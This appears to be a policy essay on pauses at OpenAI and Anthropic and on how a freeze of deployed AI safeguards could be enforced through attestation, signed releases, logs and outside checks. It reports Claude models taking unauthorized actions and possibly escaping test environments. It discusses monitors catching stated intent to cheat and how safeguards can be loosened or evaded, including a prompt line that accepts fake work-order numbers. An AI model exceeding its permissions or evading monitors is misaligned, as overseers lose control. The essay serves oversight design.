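During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, because it cannot yet trust the model to behave well. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the barriers. At the second stage, employees who use a model may connect it to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI depends more on the model's training and on monitoring. It therefore tests how easily monitors can catch a model misbehaving. A model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat while it reasons.

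OpenAI has argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but the company treats that as a goal.

These reviews take place when a model is about to move from one stage to the next. If the grid operator's vendor replaces the misuse classifier on a model that customers already use, the model stays at the same stage, so a stage review would not necessarily catch the change.

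### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, after Claude models had taken unauthorized actions during tests. The models had deliberately been run without their normal cyber safeguards for these tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, worked on safeguards and security instead. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its normal work.

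Some of this began before the incidents became public in July. Fortune (2026) dates the first transfers of engineers to April. Anthropic also built a system that monitors a model's actions as it works. If the model appears to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Outsiders learned of the pause only when Anthropic announced it at the end of August. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The two statements may be compatible, because the companies' incidents differed and Anthropic's models had been running without their usual safeguards. But nobody outside the company could check the claim about guardrails when Anthropic made it.

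### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Anthropic says its next restrictions did not follow an incident. In September, Dario Amodei had argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law and described similar steps the company was already taking. Amodei still considers a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

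Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay will last longer if Amodei is not satisfied with safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. The wait is meant to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.

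The 14-day wait is the closest of these measures to a change freeze in form, because it has a fixed length and begins automatically. But it starts with each new model, regardless of the level of risk in the outside world. It also limits what Anthropic may use the model for, while leaving the company free to change the model's safeguards.

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about how much the pause meant. One asked whether anybody could distinguish it from a normal cycle, in which a company finishes pretraining some models and then uses its time and computing power for later stages of training. Another replied that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, and that this was expensive. A third expected a whistleblower to come forward if the company used the announcement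 as cover for racing ahead.

The doubt is reasonable, because a company can delay pretraining and use its computers for other training. The staff transfers are better evidence of a sacrifice. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. But these figures also come from the company, and an outsider could not easily tell how much the transfers slowed the next model.

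A delay holds back more progress when the company is moving faster. Weeks before the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, stopping all such work for six weeks would now hold back about as much progress as stopping it for 12 weeks would have in 2025. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, so the real effect must be smaller.

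### Faster changes to safeguards

During every pause, the company changed its safeguards faster than usual. The table compares what it held back with what it changed.

| Restriction | Work held back | Safeguards changed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; many Astra workloads | Stronger isolation and network controls; wider monitoring; training that discourages deception and attempts to bypass safeguards | Infosecurity Magazine |
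| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the improper internet access | Exame |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments; new product features | Automatic blocks on apparent escapes; most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters cut off by default | Fortune |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new advanced models | Restricted clusters that protect model weights; better training data and environments; in-house replacements for outside software | Mathur |

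A freeze on safety components would instead have left the safeguards unchanged while other work continued. It would also have kept OpenAI from restarting, because the company had required itself to install better monitors and network controls first. The pauses are therefore evidence that developers can stop risky work at short notice and restart it after a review. They provide almost no evidence about whether it is wise to leave a misuse classifier unchanged during an attack.

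The pauses let OpenAI and Anthropic make repairs without rushing and gave staff a chance to find faults before the risky work resumed. Anthropic had the same advantage when it repaired Fable 5's classifier with the model offline.

A pause in training affects customers little at first, because they can keep using existing models. Exame notes that OpenAI's new barriers applied to research environments, which are separate from the ones customers use. The grid operator's vendor has no such separation, so it could stop the risky activity only by withdrawing or restricting the assistant itself.

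### What the companies say it cost them

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a total, but it estimated that the new safeguards would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 percent (Fortune, 2026). Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of safety monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The article predicted that customers would instead wait longer for new products.

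OpenAI has also complained that it had to suspend training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"). The company uses this to argue for shared rules, under which a cautious company would not fall behind.

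Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, both internally and commercially. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, delaying everything by six weeks would halve its lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. One day's trading can't show why the price moved, but it gives no support to the idea that safety delays always lower a company's share price.

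A freeze on safety components would give rivals little advantage, because a developer that leaves its classifiers unchanged for two weeks can keep training its next model. The main drawback would be delayed repairs. If the freeze also covered the weights of deployed models, it would delay commercial upgrades too, and developers would again worry about falling behind rivals.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

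Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company explained, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In place of the promise, Anthropic said it would install safeguards, publish its safety evaluations and explain how it was handling each risk.

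The argument is plausible if rivals are close behind and less careful. It is weaker if the careful developer has a comfortable lead, or if its pause would persuade others to pause too. Amodei relies on that kind of influence in his November essay, which describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread because talented recruits and customers prefer them.

thezvi complains that under the new policy, Anthropic is no longer bound to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. theaimonitor, in *The Voluntary Brake*, compares the company to a pilot with an unresolved fault on the checklist who has just watched a rival take off. However sincere the pilot is, the checklist means little unless someone outside the cockpit can stop the flight or impose a penalty afterwards.

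Anthropic had changed a promise before. Its 2023 policy committed it to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025 with third-level protections but without the detailed definition it had promised. Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated, pointed to a revision from October 2024, and noted that its current policy contained thresholds for the fourth level, although these were less specific than originally promised. A marked-up comparison on its website discussed the change, but the main version history did not point it out.

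Later in 2026, both companies did more than their written policies required, which partly counters the criticism. Anthropic paused work twice after dropping its pledge to do so. OpenAI had committed to pause at the Critical level, as Fortune notes, but it restricted Astra before making the firm finding that would have triggered that commitment. A pledge still matters when a company wants to continue and its staff or the public want it to stop, because they can point to a specific promise. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalize its November measures over time, which suggests that for now it could change them as easily as it dropped the pledge.

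thezvi finds a similar weakness in Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would realize this. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, since the fear of authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

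### Whether anyone could have stopped an early restart

No outsider appears to have had the authority to keep either company's work on hold. At OpenAI, the decision was up to the company's leaders, overseen only by its own board. The company voluntarily told the White House about the delay to Astra. Exame points out that OpenAI itself judged the protections good enough to resume training in October, and that the company admitted future models might find other gaps.

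METR and Redwood Research could find and publish faults, but they could not decide whether to restart training. The outside assessors OpenAI announced in November have "very narrow scopes to their access", according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). California sued OpenAI that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. The suit may lead to more caution in future restarts, but OpenAI had resumed the paused training weeks before the suit.

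Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves open how to enforce them and what role governments would play.

The companies' own staff were best placed to object. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns before GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, and restarting a large training run involves many employees who might protest or talk to a reporter. A developer could break a freeze on safety components much more quietly, since one person can change the score at which a classifier blocks content in minutes.

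## How a freeze could be enforced and checked

If the grid operator's vendor quietly raised its classifier's blocking score during a freeze, the operator might notice only after something went wrong. To enforce the freeze, someone outside the vendor would have to detect the change and have the power to reverse or penalize it. The technology for detecting changes is more developed than the powers to act on them.

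### Fingerprints, signatures, attestation, logs and spare copies

The vendor could give an agency a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights before an alert. The fingerprint is a short string that changes whenever the file does, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. An inspector who later calculated the same string would know that the file had not changed, but not whether the vendor was using that file to answer customers. With a static deployment, the customer holds the file and can check it directly.

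Signed releases can prevent a change as well as reveal it. The vendor sets its servers to load a component only if two parties have signed the file. Suppose the vendor, an outside reviewer and the agency each hold a secret signing key, and the servers accept signatures from any two of them. At least one signature then always comes from outside the vendor, and a repair can still go ahead if either the reviewer or the agency is unavailable. Under this rule, the person who edited Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. could not have done it alone. However, an administrator with enough access could switch the rule off, and a reviewer might sign a harmful file without understanding what it does.

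Hardware attestation helps to show what software is running. Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The processor then calculates a fingerprint of the software that loads there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An inspector can remotely check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the approved one.

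The attested software must then check the model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose attested software includes the approved fingerprints of the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model), and won't start the model if the files don't match. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the graphics processor's own report identifies the processor's firmware and driver, so an inspector who looked only at that report would miss these checks.

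Speed is no longer a strong objection to protected computing on graphics processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described it as limited to one processor at a time, but Asad and Grunseid have since measured it on eight. Protection slowed a model with 229 billion weights by about 1.5 percent on four processors and about 3 percent on eight, although poorly configured software reduced speed by 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

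According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints, and trust in the chip maker. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from a computer's protected areas by attaching a device to its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers this attack harder in a guarded data center, but that offers little assurance if the guards work for the vendor under inspection.

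An append-only log records the history of changes. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The vendor could rebuild the chain from that point on, but an outsider who had kept a recent fingerprint could detect the rewrite. Fingerprints can't be used to detect a change that nobody logged. To limit unlogged changes, the vendor could have its attested software load only files listed in the log. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, intermediary programs also confirm that they are connected to the expected log, which makes it harder for an operator to substitute another.

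Finally, a customer or third party could hold a copy of the approved version. The holder could rerun old questions on it to see whether the vendor's answers have changed, and could restore it if the vendor deleted its own copy. But each extra copy gives thieves another target, and a copy of the weights alone would not reproduce the service.

### Matching weights with different behavior

In an invented example, an alert begins on Monday and the vendor registers the fingerprint of its model's weights. On Wednesday, after complaints about refused questions, an employee raises the classifier's blocking score from 0.80 to 0.90. Another employee adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to treat anyone who gives a work-order number as a confirmed engineer. An inspector checks the weights on Thursday.

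| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | 7c1e…04 | 7c1e…04 |
| Fingerprint of the classifier | b420…9d | b420…9d |
| Blocking score | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Fingerprint of the system prompt | 5d08…e1 | c27b…38 |
| Hostile request with a danger score of 0.84 | The classifier blocks it | It reaches the model |
| Hostile request with a danger score of 0.70 and a made-up work-order number | It reaches the model, which refuses | It reaches the model, which answers |

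The weights match, so an inspector who checked only the weights would report that the vendor had complied. Both changes are loosening changes, which would have required independent approval under an Elevated alert on the illustrative scale.

The inspector needs a fingerprint that covers every safety component. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does part of this. It fingerprints the weights once, at startup, then signs a statement for each answer that ties together the model, the input, the system prompt and the output, so Thursday's statements would show a different prompt. *KNOX* (2026) does something similar for the policy that limits what an AI system may do during a task. It signs the policy together with the inputs it came from, so nobody can later swap in a more permissive one.

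The blocking score is harder to cover if the classifier looks it up in a database for each request. The processor measures the software when it loads, so changing the score in the database doesn't change the measurement. The vendor could move the score into the measured software, but would then have to reload the classifier to lower the score during an attack. A better design might let the classifier accept a lower score from the database at any time but reject any score above a limit written into the measured software. The vendor could then lower the score in seconds, but would need new software with a new fingerprint to raise it above the limit. This design is an illustration, and none of the systems above is known to include it.

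In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested attestation on a safeguard instead of a model. They placed open-source filters around an AI agent inside a protected environment on Amazon's servers, and had the environment sign a statement with each answer. They altered a line of the filter's code in ten trials, and the check detected every change, as well as all 100 tampered statements and all 100 altered answers. Running in the protected environment made responses and filtering 25 to 38 percent slower.

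The method proves that a particular filter ran, but not that it worked. One filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in the test. Users also need to see the filter's code to verify it, which lets a dishonest developer practice evading the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. The grid operator's vendor would not want to publish its misuse classifier during a wave of attacks. It could instead show the code to the reviewer in confidence, and the operator could rely on the reviewer's approval.

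### Checks that don't need the provider's help

Attestation works only if the provider adopts it, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. Several groups have instead tried to tell from a model's answers whether the provider has changed it.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. Chauvin and colleagues' earlier method needed word probabilities, which most providers don't return. With randomness set to its minimum, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, however, two first words have almost the same probability, so either may appear. Even a slight change to the weights can make one clearly more probable, so that the other stops appearing.

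The method sends five such prompts, three times each. If two words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 1 in 4. The chance of this on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. The researchers also counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days.

Researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. For one of these, the public changelog of the provider, Together AI, confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Checking every hour would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. In a separate, wider search, the researchers could not set up the method on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

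In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. They caution that an endpoint that passes once may change later, so a freeze would need repeated checks.

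A third party that holds an approved copy can run a stricter test. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed the provider's answers into a trusted copy of the model, using the same settings and seed for the random choices. An honest provider's tokens (words or parts of words) match the copy's predictions more than 98 percent of the time. With 300 tokens, the test could detect almost perfectly when a provider had stored the weights at much lower precision. A small increase in randomness was harder to detect in one model when honest providers used different types of processor. The test should also detect a hidden change to the system prompt, because the trusted copy would still use the old one.

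Mathematical proofs could in principle replace the trusted copy, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a small model.

None of these tests targets a separate misuse classifier either, and some ignore changes that would matter in a freeze. *API-TAIL* (2026), which looks for providers that send some requests to a cheaper model, treats different default system prompts and settings as legitimate variation so that it doesn't accuse honest companies. But a new system prompt may violate a freeze, so an inspector would need to detect it.

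The grid operator could fill some of this gap by sending the assistant the same questions every morning, including a few about protective relays. The operator would soon notice if a new classifier blocked them. Checking whether safeguards have been loosened is harder because the operator would have to send hostile requests, and the vendor might block its account. If the vendor exempted a test account, it would know which requests were tests. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognize monitoring queries and give them consistent answers, although other users might then expose the inconsistency.

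### Who could stop a change or allow it to resume

An inspector who finds a forbidden change needs somebody with the authority to stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out detailed rules for this authority in a hypothetical project where the American government controls all development of the most advanced AI.

Any member of staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run at once. The instruction would go through one designated person, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. For example, the staff member might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, and news of a credible threat would reach the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. Before training resumed,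 the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The president could also order a halt.

These rules concern training and releasing models, where stopping is usually the cautious choice. Only some of them fit a change freeze, because stopping a repair can be dangerous.

The right to call a first halt would work well for changes that are still being rolled out. An engineer who saw a new classifier blocking relay questions could keep it from reaching more customers. But it would be dangerous if it let one employee lift a restriction that was holding off attackers, or block an urgent repair for days. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that insiders might use safety concerns as cover for sabotage, and offers an alternative in which staff request a halt and a compliance team quickly reviews the request. For a freeze, a halt that lapses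 after an hour unless senior staff approve it would limit the damage a bribed or mistaken employee could do.

Requiring more senior approval over time also makes sense for a freeze, because the harm from a delayed repair can grow. The safety case fits less well, because under her rules a pause continues until someone shows that it is safe to proceed, while the freeze illustrated earlier expires unless someone shows that the danger continues. A full safety case for every new classifier would also take too long. Her voting rule is easier to borrow. It requires a simple majority for decisions that are easy to reverse and a supermajority for those that may not be. A reviewing panel could approve a new classifier by simple majority but require a supermajority to approve deleting logs.

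She would also require board approval before a model gains access to more systems or data. A freeze could include that rule almost unchanged, since a model with new permissions can do harm before anyone withdraws them.

### What existing laws and promises reach

No government has given an outside body these powers over the safeguards of commercial AI systems in general. Memorandum 11 gives American agencies a right of approval, but only over systems their national security staff depend on. The arrangements in the table apply more widely.

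| Arrangement | What it provides | Does it reach changes to a deployed system? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, since 2 August 2026 | Demands for information, tests of models, orders to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fines | Partly, but it contains no express power to freeze a component |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Only afterwards, and only if the auditor examines records of changes |
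| California's auditor registry | A public list of auditors | No, because being on a list gives an auditor no power over a developer |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary promises on internal controls and outside auditing | Only if a company chooses to include such changes |

The European Commission has the strongest enforcement powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand information needed to check compliance, which could include records of changes. It can test a model and ask for access to its source code. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

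To order a freeze, the Commission would have to argue that leaving a component unchanged reduces a systemic risk. That argument might work against a developer about to remove a filter, but the Commission's powers are better suited to ordering a repair. They also usually would not apply to a vendor that adds its own classifier to someone else's model.

An annual audit comes too late to protect anyone during a 14-day alert, though the prospect of one might deter a vendor from breaking the rules. Its value depends on the standard the auditor applies. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the annual audits in a federal law OpenAI proposed in June would test whether a company had followed its own safety framework, not whether its published reports were complete. If the framework did not mention freezes, a company could change its classifiers throughout an alert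 and still pass. Khan suggests that developers file confidential, unredacted versions of their reports with a regulator. They could file a change log at the same time.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that used it to introduce two-party signing for safety components could later drop the practice freely.

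Evaluators inside the companies could see a change much sooner than an annual auditor would. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Neither company appears to have said publicly that these evaluators can read records of changes to deployed safeguards or stop a change. The narrow access given to OpenAI's outside assessors in November is not encouraging, although METR and Redwood Research's pilot review shows how much outsiders can find.

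Giving evaluators access to change records would be a modest addition. They would need a live copy of the append-only log, the list of approved changes and a way to check the log against attested software. Evaluators who also had a signing key could enforce a freeze, but they would share responsibility for any repair they delayed.

### Where enforcement would break down

Nobody can freeze openly released weights, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. A freeze could still bind companies that host such a model for others. Compliance would be relatively easy to check, since an inspector can download the published weights and use them as the trusted copy for comparison. The freeze would not stop an attacker from running a modified copy on private computers.

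Foreign providers raise a similar problem. The AI Act covers models offered in the European Union wherever the developer is based, but collecting a fine from a company with no European staff or assets would be difficult. Some resellers are hard even to identify. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities, and four had shut down by the time of writing. A government could more easily require its own grid operators and hospitals to buy only from providers that attest to what they run, though attackers could still use other providers.

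A faction that controlled the emergency powers could use a freeze to lock in a weakened safeguard. Suppose a government wanted a model to help identify protesters, and an official had persuaded the vendor to remove the filter that prevented this. The official could declare an alert the next day, and the resulting freeze would stop the vendor from restoring the filter. A faction inside a company could do the same by invoking the freeze just after loosening a safeguard. Two-party signing would not help if the same faction chose both signers.

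Hastings-Woodhouse's models for an independent board offer a partial defense. One is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. Its five members need Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. End dates for a freeze and a second body to confirm an Emergency would also help. The most useful safeguard would be a rule that a freeze never prevents a return to the stricter of two recently approved settings. The vendor could then restore the filter even if the official objected, though a rule can't protect an employee whom the official threatens.

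The last danger is that an honest enforcer may be too slow. Under OpenAI's June proposal, a federal body would have to evaluate powerful models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if its evaluation missed the deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only if the evaluator had enough staff to keep up. The same month, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. For a freeze, the worst combination would be a power to block changes and too few people to review them, because attackers would benefit from every hour a change waited for review.

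A deadline would help if a reviewer's silence let urgent repairs through but not loosening changes, as in the emergency procedure illustrated earlier.

A channel for urgent messages can be made fast. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system the American government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the time for critical reports to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. But that system only had to deliver messages, whereas a freeze reviewer has to test software.

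Suppose 200 vendors each requested two reviews during a 14-day alert, and each review took one person four hours. The 400 reviews would take 1,600 hours. If the work were spread evenly over the alert, about five reviewers would be busy at any time, day and night. If half the requests arrived in the first two days, as they might when a new attack method became public, the agency would need about 17 people working at once, day and night, to finish them in that time.
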